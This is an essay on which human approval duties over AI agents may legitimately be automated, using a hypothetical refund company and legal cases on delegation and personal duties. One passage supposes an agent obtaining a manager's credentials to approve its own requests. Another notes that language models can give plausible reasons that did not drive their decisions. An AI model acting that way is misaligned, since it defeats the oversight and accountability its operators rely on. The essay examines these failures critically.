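# Which Oversight Duties over AI Agents Can Legitimately Be Automated

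## What a required human approval is and how it gets automated

An approval requirement is a rule that an action may not go ahead until someone approves it. Such rules existed long before AI. For example, a large cheque may need a second signature, and an expense claim may need a manager's initials. Laws, regulators, contracts and company policies now apply such rules to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. The rule normally requires the approver to be a person, but in practice the approval may come from a script, an instruction the approver gave months earlier, or another AI system. People who agree that agents need oversight disagree about when such a substitute is legitimate, largely because they have different views of what the approval is for.

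### An agent and its permissions

An AI agent acts directly on other software, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish agentic from merely generative AI. Singapore's infocomm regulator, IMDA, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed definition, but agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal that a user has set.

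*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates an agent's model from its harness, the surrounding software that holds the tools, credentials and approval gates. A weak model can have more authority to act than a strong one if its harness holds broader credentials. The harness also enforces any approval requirement. When the model proposes an action, the harness either releases it or holds it until an approval arrives.

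Users who delegate a task to an agent also give it authority, and they care how the agent uses it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines Reddit complaints about delegated work. It counts taking consequential actions without approval as a failure of delegation, along with exceeding the scope of the request and falsely claiming to have finished.

IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve only significant steps such as any payment, approve only critical steps such as "making a payment above a predefined amount", or just observe, with audits afterwards.

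### Two hundred refunds a day

For example, a company might use an AI agent to issue refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and decides whether the company owes money. It pays refunds of up to $5,000 on its own, but company policy requires a finance manager to approve each larger refund, and 200 requests for approval arrive each day.

More than a million dollars a day therefore depends on her approval. If she did nothing else in an eight-hour day, she would have 2.4 minutes for each request, and she presumably has other work. That may be enough time to look over an order history, but not to call the customer or check with the warehouse.

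The company wrote this policy for itself and can change it at any time. Other approval requirements come from outside the company, and their source determines who can relax them.

Legislatures seldom write the rule as plainly as the refund policy does. Article 22(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal consequences for a person or significantly affect them. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains that meaningful human intervention takes a decision out of that category. The law therefore gives organisations a reason to involve a person, though it does not require them to appoint an approver. It also sets a standard, meaningful human involvement, for telling a human decision from an automated one with a token human step. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.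 Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship, lists the tasks the article assigns to people: monitoring, detecting, interpreting, intervening and deciding when to stop. The list does not include approving each action in advance, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets the general oversight duty as requiring confirmation prompts before high-impact steps when agents take irreversible actions. Rules on facial recognition come closer to the refund policy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point to EU and Colorado lawmakers who put a person in place to verify the system's identifications.

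Regulators also issue guidance, which is usually less binding. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a self-assessment list called *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Under the checklist, more than one person independently checks high-stakes decisions, such as withdrawal of funds. The EDPS states that the list is not designed as a formal test of compliance.

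Agreements can also require human approval. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and begin garnishing their wages with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that after a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. Michigan could not drop that commitment as freely as the refund company could raise its threshold to $20,000.

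### Approval among the other oversight duties

Approval is one duty among several, and writers on oversight often run them together. The study *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) sorted what software developers do to oversee their agents into instructions and limits set beforehand, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards. Approval has no heading of its own there. The EDPS checklist covers logs, authority to halt a system and root-cause analysis after failures. Put in terms of the refund company, the duties look like this:

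| Duty | What it consists of | At the refund company |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Deciding what the agent may do alone | The finance director fixes the $5,000 line |
| Screening | Checking actions for known signs of trouble and holding the suspicious ones | A filter catches two refunds for the same order |
| Approving | Allowing or refusing a particular action before it happens | The manager releases a refund of $7,200 |
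| Monitoring | Watching the agent's work as it runs | An analyst notices that refunds have doubled since noon |
| Logging | Recording what the agent did and who allowed it | The payment system stores each request and decision |
| Stopping | Halting the agent | The analyst suspends all payments |
| Investigating | Finding out after a failure what went wrong | Auditors trace a wrongly paid refund |

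Approval differs from other oversight duties because the action can't go ahead without it. Refunds continue when the analyst is off sick, but the large ones stop when the manager is. Screening is the closest to approval, since a filter can also hold a payment back, but a refund that passes the filter has only not looked suspicious, and nobody has yet given permission for it.

This also explains why automating only some of these duties is contentious. Nobody thinks a clerk should write the log by hand, since software has done that for decades and does it better. But a rule that requires a manager's approval seems to require something from her in particular, so having a machine produce the approval is contentious.

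### Six ways to supply the approval

Producing the approval is technically easy. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes a worked example for expense claims. The program validates the claim, reports it as pending and then pauses for up to seven days. A companion function sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. Once an approval call arrives, the program processes the expense, and an audit table can store the decision, the time and the name of whoever decided. The calling code supplies that name, and in the sample screen the Approve button passes "admin". A careful company would take the name from a login session instead, but the program would still accept any valid call from that session, whether a person or another program sent it.

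Suppose the agent proposes a refund of $7,200. The manager may read the file, see that the customer returned three of the four machines, and refuse to refund the full amount. Whoever wrote the policy presumably had this kind of review in mind.

She may also click without reading. At five seconds a click, she clears the day's 200 requests in under 17 minutes. The log is accurate only in that she did press the button. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser distinguish apparent from actual human involvement in automated decisions, and her clicks are a clear example of apparent involvement. She need not be lazy to do this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows from answering many approval requests, is a common complaint among users of agents.

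Alternatively, the finance manager's deputy may decide. Someone then does read the file and exercise judgment, but whether the deputy is the right person depends on whether "finance manager" in the policy means a named individual, whoever holds the post, or anyone of sufficient seniority. Policies often leave this open because nobody thought about it. If the deputy uses a separate login, the record at least shows who looked at the file.

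A standing rule is an instruction that approves in advance every action of a described kind. The manager might direct the system to approve any refund up to $10,000 once the warehouse has confirmed the return. She has then used her judgment on a whole class of refunds before any of them existed. The company did much the same when it set the threshold at $5,000, since it approved every smaller refund in advance, and hardly anyone would object to that. It is harder to say whether she may use her own rule to approve some of the larger refunds, when the policy gave her those to review one by one.

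A script might approve requests under her login, sending the approval call whenever one appears in the queue. It might apply the same test as her standing rule and release the same refunds, but the record would differ, showing her name beside each refund and the time she supposedly decided it. She may have written the script, or a colleague may have, with or without telling her. If the agent obtains her credentials and runs the script, it is approving its own requests, which violates separation of duties, the rule that whoever requests or performs an action may not also approve it.

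Finally, the company may install an AI reviewer, an AI system that approves or blocks an AI agent's actions. It reads the complaint, the order history and the policy, and it can refuse the $7,200 refund for a reason that no standing rule covers. Unlike the manager who just clicks approve, it examines every refund, but no person considers any of them.

Real arrangements mix these. For example, the manager could read ten requests herself and let an AI reviewer clear the other 190. Her decision to rely on the reviewer then works as a standing rule covering those 190.

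### What the approval is for

Whether any of these counts as the approval the policy requires depends on the purpose of the requirement. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, finds three purposes for human oversight in the literature: improving the system's performance, bringing the value of human agency into it, and locating responsibility. For an approval requirement, these purposes correspond to catching errors, including human judgment in the decision, and establishing who is responsible for it.

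Michigan's fraud-detection system, MIDAS, shows why people expect human review to reduce errors. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit put the system's error rate at 93 percent, while 44 percent of fraud findings were wrong when a human reviewer took part. That is still a very poor rate for a safeguard. Neither number comes from an experiment, so the gap may partly reflect which cases reached a reviewer.

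The case for human judgment rests on how people are treated rather than on accuracy. A person refused a refund, a job or parole may want reasons from someone they can argue with, and some writers think that letting a machine decide such things treats people as objects, whatever its error rate. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. But it mattered far more whether the data had been gathered for that particular decision or aggregated by a third party.

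A careless approval serves the purpose of assigning responsibility more easily than any other, which is a reason for suspicion. The manager who clicks 200 times catches no errors and exercises no judgment, but auditors will find her name on every refund. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for the two 737 Max crashes, but investigators then found a design flaw in the flight-control system.

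These three purposes are a simplification, since Crootof and colleagues count nine possible roles for a human in the loop, including slowing a process down and preserving somebody's job. Goldenfein doubts that human oversight serves even the main three, citing studies that consistently indicate that it does not improve performance, does not bring automation under human agency, and places responsibility on people improperly. But Goldenfein also criticises this literature for drawing general findings from highly stylised experiments, so they may not hold in any single workplace.

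"Human oversight" can refer to different jobs, which is part of the difficulty. Goldenfein distinguishes legal regimes that require a human as final decision-maker, as system operator or as supply-chain input, each with different consequences for who is accountable. The finance manager is a final decision-maker, since no large refund goes out until she agrees. The analyst who watches the totals and can halt the agent is a system operator, and may never decide a single refund. The tasks in Article 14 of the AI Act are much like the analyst's. A supply-chain input might be a team at an outside firm that sorts doubtful claims. The refund company buys that team's labour much as it buys software.

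Taken literally, a human approval requirement means that a person makes the final decision. If a company installs an AI to review refunds and asks the manager who used to approve them to monitor it instead, she becomes a system operator. The company still has a human overseer, and its refund decisions may even improve, but her job has changed, and someone should check whether the rule permits that.

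People answer that differently depending on which purpose they put first. Some put responsibility first and would let the manager delegate the checking to a deputy, a rule or a machine, as long as she answers for the result. Others hold that some approvals must be a person's own judgment, so they accept no substitute for those approvals, however well it performs. Others put catching errors first and would let the more accurate checker decide, so the manager should approve refunds only if she catches more bad ones than the alternative.

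In tort law, the law of civil wrongs, someone with a non-delegable duty can still have another person do the work, but remains liable if that person does it badly. A personal duty must be performed by the named person. If the refund policy imposes a personal duty on the manager, she breaches it by leaving the decision to her deputy, even if the deputy never makes a mistake.

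## The case for delegating the work and keeping the responsibility

A company can only act through others, so a clerk, a contractor or a machine pays each of its refunds. Courts have mostly let those who hold important duties delegate them, rather than requiring them to act in person, and have held the person or body at the top responsible for the result. People who put responsibility first want approval requirements to work the same way.

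### Who answers for a careless contractor

English judges have worked this out in most detail for injuries that contractors cause. In July 2000 a ten-year-old pupil got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Essex and suffered a serious brain injury. She alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent, but a contractor had supplied both, and neither worked for the education authority responsible for her school. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the authority could still be liable.

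Courts usually hold employers liable through vicarious liability. If an employee commits a tort at work, the employer has to pay for it as a matter of public policy, even though the employer did nothing wrong and may not have owed the victim any duty. Courts have extended this to relationships that resemble employment, but never to truly independent contractors, so the girl could not rely on it.

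Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, looked instead at what the authority had taken on. Normally people only have to take care in what they do themselves. A non-delegable duty makes them answer for a contractor's care as well, even though the work itself "may well be delegable, and usually is". Leaving aside a separate group of cases about hazardous work, Lord Sumption found five features that mark such a duty:

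1. The victim is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection.
2. The two already have a relationship that puts the victim in the defendant's custody or care, and from which a court can infer that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect them.
3. The victim has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty personally, through employees or through outsiders.
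4. The defendant has handed an outsider a function that is an integral part of the duty, along with the control over the victim that goes with it.
5. The outsider was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

The swimming lesson had all five, at least on the facts then before the court, so the judges let the claim go ahead. If the girl could prove negligence, the authority would be liable however carefully it had chosen the contractor. Judges have accepted since the 1880s that a defendant in this position may still protect itself by taking an indemnity from the contractor.

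Lord Sumption also quoted a 1938 ruling on an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, which supports a stronger claim. In it, Lord Macmillan said that an owner who lacks the technical qualifications not only may but must perform the duty through someone else. Requiring the owner's personal attention would have made the workplace more dangerous. A manager with 2.4 minutes for each refund might similarly argue that requiring her to approve each one personally makes the process less safe.

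But *Woodland* doesn't establish that responsibility always stays with whoever delegates. Lord Sumption called non-delegable duties exceptional and wanted to prevent "the exception from eating up the rule". A high degree of risk is not enough to create one. If a school only has to arrange a service, and chooses the provider with care, it isn't liable for the provider's negligence. For that reason, he approved an earlier decision that an education authority wasn't liable for a taxi firm it had hired to drive children to school. So anyone who wants the delegator to keep responsibility often has to write that into a contract, statute or policy.

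### Deciding in a minister's name

Tort law determines who pays for careless work, but for an approval it matters more whose decision it is. British public law addresses this with the Carltona principle, named after a wartime case. Regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition property, and an assistant secretary in the ministry decided to requisition Carltona's factory. The company argued that a commissioner should have decided personally, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 1943. Lord Greene said that ministers have functions "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", and that responsible officials normally exercise them under the minister's authority. The official's decision counts as the minister's, and the minister answers for it to Parliament.

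The UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) illustrates a limit to the principle. In July 1973, when the British government was detaining suspected terrorists in Northern Ireland without trial, a junior minister signed an interim custody order against Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin. Adams tried to escape twice and received prison sentences of 18 months and three years for the attempts. Decades later he learned of a 1974 legal opinion, released under the 30-year rule for government papers, that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered each case personally. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered Adams's case.

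The legislation dealt with making an order and signing it in separate paragraphs. An order could be made where it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism, while a junior minister could sign "an interim custody order of the Secretary of State". Lord Kerr, writing for a unanimous court, concluded that Parliament had separated the two tasks on purpose, so a junior minister could sign an order but not decide to make one. He also gave weight to the seriousness of the power, which allowed detention without trial and potentially without limit. Deciding personally would not have been an impossible burden, since a later Secretary of State, Merlyn Rees, considered every order himself. The court quashed both convictions.

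In an earlier case, *Doody*, the workload had instead supported delegation. The case concerned how long prisoners serving life sentences must wait before ministers could consider releasing them. The Home Secretary had 274 mandatory life sentences to consider in 1990, and the courts let junior ministers take some of those decisions. The finance manager, by comparison, gets 200 refunds in a day.

The government still rejects the Supreme Court's ruling, which the Northern Ireland Secretary, Hilary Benn, called an erroneous interpretation in *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), a written statement to Parliament. Benn said that two clauses of the bill would retrospectively treat any custody order made by a junior minister as the Secretary of State's own. A 2023 Act had already tried to reverse the ruling. The Irish Times' *New UK legislation moves to block payouts to Gerry Adams* (2025)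 reported that the High Court had found those provisions incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, though they stay in force until the new bill becomes law. The Lords debated the bill at second reading on 2 December 2026, according to 4ni's *Lords Debate Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2026). Benn's two clauses concern custody orders, so even if the bill passes, Lord Kerr's way of reading other statutes, by their wording, their structure and the gravity of the power, would still stand.

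### When the delegate is software

The swimming teacher could be sued, and the assistant secretary could be dismissed. Software is neither a legal person nor an official, so neither line of cases obviously covers it.

Someone with a non-delegable duty is probably liable when an AI causes the harm they had to guard against, even if they were not negligent in using it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal initiative that the Ministry of Justice supports, reached this conclusion in its July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms. Its examples are a hospital's duty to treat patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. The statement does not bind the courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026). The conclusion fits the reasoning in *Woodland*, because the claim there was against the authority for breach of its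 own duty, and the victim did not need the contractor to be able to pay.

Vicarious liability, by contrast, requires a person who has committed a tort, so the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, only for another person's negligent misuse of one. If a clerk's careless mistake injures a stranger, the firm has to pay. If the firm replaces the clerk with software that makes the same mistake, no employee has done anything wrong, and the stranger has to show that the firm was negligent in choosing or supervising the software, or find some other ground for a claim. Delegating to a machine can therefore reduce the principal's responsibility, even though the case for delegating depends on the principal keeping it.

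Lady Hale noticed a similar gap for outsourcing in *Woodland*. She imagined three girls, each injured through carelessness in a school swimming lesson. The first attends a private school and has a contract with it, the second's school employs its own swimming teachers, and the third's school has hired a contractor. She doubted that an ordinary person would understand why only the third girl could not sue her school. The same person might be just as puzzled if a customer's rights depended on whether a clerk or a program had made the mistake.

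The Carltona principle is harder to extend to software. Part of Lord Greene's reasoning applies with little change, since ministers have too much to do and can accept responsibility for a program as well as for a civil servant. But Lord Greene had "responsible officials" in mind, and in *Doody*, Lord Justice Staughton relied on junior ministers being themselves answerable to Parliament. An official can object to an improper instruction and later explain to an inquiry what happened. Software can also produce an explanation, but it can't be disciplined for a false one. A department could preserve most of the chain of accountability by putting a named official in charge of the software. If nobody supervised it, the minister would be answering for decisions that no official had taken or could defend, which Lord Greene's reasoning does little to support.

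### Borrowing from administrative law

American lawyers have approached the problem through the rule that Congress, when it delegates power to a government agency, must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argued that delegation to machine-learning algorithms could satisfy this rule more easily than delegation to people, because such an algorithm only works if somebody specifies an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. Courts have accepted goals as vague as "the public interest", so they should accept a precise one.

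They then considered why American courts dislike Congress giving lawmaking power to private companies. The main reason is that companies may act in their own interest, and an algorithm has no interests of its own as long as authorised officials set its goals. Officials also keep control, since they can reject what the algorithm produces, change it or switch it off. Agencies already rely on instruments, and a food inspector who checks the temperature of stored fish has not delegated anything to the thermometer. In a case about radio station ownership, a court let the regulator use a private company's audience figures because the regulator remained "the sole arbiter" of the public interest.

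Coglianese and Lehr extended this to statutes that give a power to "the Secretary" or "the Administrator". An agency head may rely on aides because the head can still override them, and Coglianese and Lehr thought the same applied to algorithms. On this reading, a statute that names an officer does not by itself bar that officer from relying on an algorithm.

The argument has weakened over time because Coglianese and Lehr had in mind systems that predict an outcome and optimise a goal someone has written down. An AI reviewer that weighs a customer's complaint against a refund policy usually works from instructions in ordinary language, so nobody has specified its goal nearly as precisely as they describe. Unlike a thermometer, it also decides the outcome if its approval releases the money.

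Using this argument to justify automating human approval would also be circular. To show that humans keep ultimate control, Coglianese and Lehr pointed out that an official may still have to sign or approve the resulting rule. That supports using an algorithm to prepare a decision, but it doesn't support automating the signature, because the human signature was one of the things that made the delegation acceptable. Officials would still have the power to override the system or switch it off, but Coglianese and Lehr conceded that they may be unable to use it in time when a system acts quickly.

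Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, gave more attention to the conditions for delegation. Legislatures set up agencies that know more than they do and whose aims may drift from theirs, and courts then have to review decisions they may not be equipped to make. Caputo saw the same two problems in delegating to AI. Administrative law handles them by limiting what an agency may decide and by checking how it decided. Congress must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Courts require an agency to consider the evidence and give its real reasons, not a justification invented afterwards. People whom a proposed rule would affect can comment on it.

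For AI, this would mean delegating for specific, limited purposes and keeping some matters for people. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI company lets an AI allocate the effort spent testing its systems for dangerous behaviour. The AI has to explain the allocation, and a human approves any very large change. In another, an AI does the research for setting a risk threshold, though an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result.

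Caputo called the analysis preliminary, and one part of it, the requirement to give reasons, works less well for AI than for agencies. A court can question an agency's officials and compare their reasons with the documents they wrote at the time. A language model can generate a plausible reason whether or not that reason produced the decision. Caputo hoped that inspecting a model's internal workings or monitoring its reasoning might eventually give a better guarantee than people have with human agencies. Until they do, the requirement is easier for AI to meet and less informative. Caputo also noted that in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer. Coglianese and Lehr had relied on that deference when they predicted that courts would accept an agency's choice to use algorithms.

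### The refund company delegates

Suppose the finance manager takes this advice. She lets an AI reviewer approve refunds between $5,000 and $20,000 and decides the larger ones herself. The reviewer has to record its reasons before it releases any money. She reads ten of its decisions each day, chosen at random, which gives her 12 minutes for each if she spends two hours on them. Customers can ask for a person to review a decision. She can suspend the reviewer at any time, and the log records that the reviewer approved the refund under her authority, not that she approved it herself.

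This is a serious arrangement, and it is hard to argue that the company was safer when she clicked through 200 requests. The policy may still not allow it. Lord Kerr's considerations in *Adams* mostly favour her, because a $7,200 refund is far less serious than detention without trial and the workload is heavy. The policy's wording is less favourable, since it requires a finance manager to approve "each" larger refund. But the company can change that word quickly, and if it does so openly, few people would have grounds to complain.

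Keeping the responsibility means different things depending on how a refund goes wrong. If the reviewer wrongly refuses $7,200, the customer can claim the money under their contract with the company, whoever or whatever refused it. Lord Sumption compared non-delegable duties to contracts because someone who contracts to do work normally promises that it will be done carefully, whoever ends up doing it. If the reviewer wrongly pays out $7,200, the company is the victim of its own mistake and nobody sues. Responsibility can then only mean that someone inside the company has to explain the loss and perhaps be penalized for it. Tort law is of little help here, so the company has to decide who that person is and what they must show to clear themselves.

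### Paying afterwards

A mistaken refund can usually be corrected, but many actions can't be undone. The accident in *Woodland* happened in July 2000, and the Supreme Court didn't rule until October 2013, when it sent the case back for a judge to find out what had happened at the pool. Damages could not reverse the brain injury. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a patient's records or sends a secret document to a competitor, liability gives the victim a claim but doesn't restore what they lost, whereas an approval requirement is meant to stop the action before it happens.

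Defenders of delegation can reply that liability also affects what people do before any harm occurs. A school that will have to pay for a contractor's negligence has a reason to look for a good contractor, and a company that will have to pay for its AI reviewer's mistakes has a reason to test it. This incentive is weaker when the damage would be more than the company could pay, or when the victims never find out who harmed them. A better reply is that actions do need to be checked beforehand, but not necessarily by a person. The company could delay irreversible actions, cap their size or have a second system examine them. That is a fair answer, but it makes the legitimacy of delegation depend on how well these substitutes perform, not simply on whether somebody will pay.

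### Blame without control

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person, as in Fink's warning about the "liability sponge". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest human, takes the blame, and this protects the technological system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had known for weeks about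 the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish argued that the attention on the operators hid the role of the people who had designed and run the plant that way, without claiming that the operators were blameless.

The finance manager could end up in the same position. Suppose the finance director buys the AI reviewer, sets its limits and tells the manager that she remains responsible for every large refund. If she can't change its instructions or switch it off, and learns of a bad refund only when the auditors do, she keeps the responsibility in little more than name.

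*Woodland* suggests a solution, because the judges put the liability on the education authority. The class teacher who had gone with the children to the pool was not the defendant. Lord Sumption said that a defendant with a non-delegable duty is liable even if he has no control over the environment in which the injury happened. That is tolerable for an institution, which chose the arrangement, can insure itself and can claim against the supplier, but it is much harder to justify for an employee. So this view of delegation is best understood as putting responsibility on the organisation, and on individuals only for what they control. The manager might fairly answer for approving the reviewer without testing it, or for ignoring a run of bad decisions in her daily sample, but she should not answer for refund number 143 as if she had read it.

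Some companies name an individual approver because a person who expects to be blamed will check more carefully. Spreading the blame across the organisation weakens that incentive, but the threat of blame only makes people more careful about things they can affect.

### Requirements about who must act

Accepting liability does not satisfy a duty that someone must perform themselves. Section 30 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, for example, requires the Secretary of State to personally make the decision to issue certain surveillance warrants. A Secretary of State who left that decision to an official and promised to pay for any mistakes would still break the law. A lawyer's duty to check what is submitted to a court may also be personal.

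Defenders of delegation can answer that such rules are uncommon and that legislators know how to write them when they want them. The 2016 Act is explicit, as were the parts of the Immigration Act 1971 that barred ministers from delegating certain powers. Where a rule merely names an office-holder, it seems reasonable to ask whether its drafters wanted that person's judgment or only someone to answer for the result. But *Adams* shows that the restriction need not be explicit. The 1972 legislation never used the word "personally", and the judges inferred the restriction from its structure and from what was at stake.

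In a further argument against the ruling, Benn said that the grounds for detaining Adams were sound and that there could be "no real doubt" that the Secretary of State would have decided the same way on the same material. The Supreme Court did not consider whether this was true. It held the order invalid because the Secretary of State had not made the decision. An AI reviewer's approval would have the same defect, even if the reviewer agreed with the named approver every time.

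## The case for approvals that only a person can give

The ruling in *Adams* makes more sense if Parliament wanted a particular person to think about the case and be able to answer for their conclusion. It looks pedantic if an approval is only a check for errors. People who put human judgment first read some approval requirements as demanding this personal thought and accountability. For those approvals, a substitute fails even when it reaches the right result, much as a candidate fails a driving test if a better driver takes it for them.

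Few people would claim that every approval must come from a person, since a $40 refund doesn't need a finance manager's judgment. The claim is strongest where somebody relies on the approver's word that they have looked at the matter, where the decision settles another person's rights, or where a legislature has given the task to a named office. Courts have dealt with all three situations and have also had to decide how much help the named person may accept.

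### The lawyer who signs

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to sign their own name on each document they file for a client. In the 1980s, the signature certified that the lawyer had read the document and, after reasonable inquiry, believed it was well grounded in fact and law. Such a signature is an attestation, a statement that something is true.

Ray LeFlore signed such a document for Northern Calloway, who accused Marvel Entertainment Group and others of infringing the copyright in his film script. The defendants pointed to papers attached to the complaint, bearing Calloway's signature, that gave them the rights. LeFlore then filed an amended complaint alleging that the defendants had forged the signatures. He maintained this allegation until trial, where the judge found too little evidence for it and the jury rejected the other claims. The judge concluded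 that Calloway's lawyers had not properly investigated the forgery allegation and imposed a $100,000 sanction on Pavelic & LeFlore, a partnership LeFlore had formed partway through the case. When the other partner, Radovan Pavelic, objected, the judge made LeFlore personally liable for half of it instead.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the firm owed nothing. Justice Scalia, writing for eight of the nine justices, accepted that partners normally answer for each other's work but thought Rule 11 was an exception. He wrote that the rule was meant to impress on the signer a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". A lawyer cannot let a trusted subordinate or partner decide whether a document is sound, because the signature also represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment".

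This is the clearest reason why a correct substitute may still be unacceptable. If a colleague or a program does all the checking, the signer's statement that they checked the document is false, even if the document is flawless. The refund company could have the same problem. Suppose its finance manager signs a statement for the auditors each quarter that she has reviewed every refund above $5,000. Once an AI takes over the reviewing, she can't truthfully sign, even if it makes fewer mistakes than she did.

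Justice Marshall dissented, but only about who should pay. He saw no conflict in holding both the lawyer and the firm accountable. He also gave a practical reason for requiring an individual's name. A court may have questions about a document months or years after it was filed, and needs to find one person who knows what is in it. Rule 11 later changed in Marshall's favour on who pays. Since 1993, it has ordinarily made the firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, while still requiring an individual to sign. An organisation can therefore pay for a bad approval without relieving the person who gave it of the duty to think.

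In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court extended the duty to clients who sign court papers. The case involved Business Guides, a publisher that planted small errors, which it called seeds, in its trade directories to catch anyone who copied them. In 1986 it asked a federal court for an urgent order against Chromatic Communications, a one-man company, claiming to have found ten seeds in Chromatic's directory. The president of Business Guides signed the application. The judge's law clerk then spent an hour telephoning the listed businesses and found that nine of the ten listings contained no error.

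An employee of Business Guides had compiled the list of seeds after publication by looking for differences between the directory and the questionnaires that businesses had filled in. She assumed that the questionnaires were right, but some contained mistakes that proofreaders had already corrected. In those cases, a matching entry in Chromatic's directory only meant that Chromatic also had the correct address. The tenth listing was for a business that did not exist, and Business Guides itself had sent it to Chromatic on a questionnaire.

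By five votes to four, the justices upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit and a sanction of $13,865.66. Good faith did not excuse the company, because anyone who signs has to make an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. Justice O'Connor explained that the judge needed to be able to trust the signature because Business Guides had filed its evidence under seal, which meant assessing it without hearing from Chromatic. She added that the judge could reasonably have given some weight to the company's risk of a penalty if it was wrong. Justice Kennedy objected in dissent that the ruling would expose uninformed people to penalties for signing papers they never needed to sign.

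The case of the company's law firm shows how much a signer may leave to others. The investigating magistrate did not recommend a sanction against the firm for the first application, because the lawyers could rely on facts from an experienced client in a matter that seemed urgent. The client's research director then found, after a few minutes of checking, that three of the ten seeds were invalid. The magistrate thought the lawyers should have questioned the other seven from that point.

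A lawyer may presumably have software draft a brief, find the precedents and check the quotations, as lawyers have always used juniors. How much the lawyer must then verify depends on the circumstances, including any sign of software errors. But the lawyer must still read the brief and decide whether the checking was good enough, and judges have penalised lawyers for filing citations that an AI invented.

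### The official who decides

A stronger version of the duty applies to officials who act much like judges. Under a 1921 statute, the US Secretary of Agriculture could cap the fees that market agencies charged for buying and selling livestock, but only after a "full hearing". In a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards, an examiner took the testimony and an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument. The Secretary then signed an order setting the fees, which stated that the entire record had been given "careful consideration". The agencies brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence, had not read their briefs, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

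The trial court struck out these allegations, but Chief Justice Hughes held in 1936 that the agencies were entitled to prove them. A hearing is for the person who will make the decision, so no hearing has taken place if that person has considered neither the evidence nor the argument. Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear" and called the duty "akin to that of a judge". The Secretary's own recital could not settle the matter either, because an official could then satisfy the statute by "mere assertion".

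The problem was that the Acting Secretary had heard the argument but took no responsibility for the order, while the Secretary took responsibility without having heard anything. If the same official had done both, the only issue would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the case, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936) left open. Hughes also allowed an examiner to take the evidence, "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, and the parties to argue in writing. Software that sorts a long record and drafts a summary would fit well enough among these kinds of help, provided that the official then weighs the evidence and doesn't merely adopt the summary's conclusion.

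If an AI reviewer at the refund company read every file and a manager just clicked on its recommendations, the one who weighed the evidence would not be the one who officially decided, as in *Morgan*. The company could fix this by having the manager read the files or by openly making the AI reviewer the decision-maker. *Morgan* is therefore a stronger argument against hiding automation behind a human name than against automation itself.

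One part of Hughes's reasoning does count against an openly automated decision. He said that the hearing exists so that whoever decides is "bound in good conscience to consider the evidence" and to be guided by nothing else. He did not have to settle whether conscience means only ignoring irrelevant matters, or taking the decision seriously because one would be ashamed to get it wrong through carelessness. Software may be better at ignoring irrelevant matters, since engineers can probably confine a program to the official record more reliably than any judge can confine a politician. But a program's compliance with its instructions is a poor replacement for taking the decision seriously in that way.

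The rule has always been narrower than its famous sentence suggests. Hughes applied it only to proceedings in which an official has to weigh evidence and make findings, not to ordinary administration. The government had cited a 1915 House of Lords decision that let a British department decide a housing appeal through its officials, but Hughes set it aside because it concerned a different sort of action. A company's refund policy is much less like a court proceeding than either the hearings Hughes described or the housing appeal.

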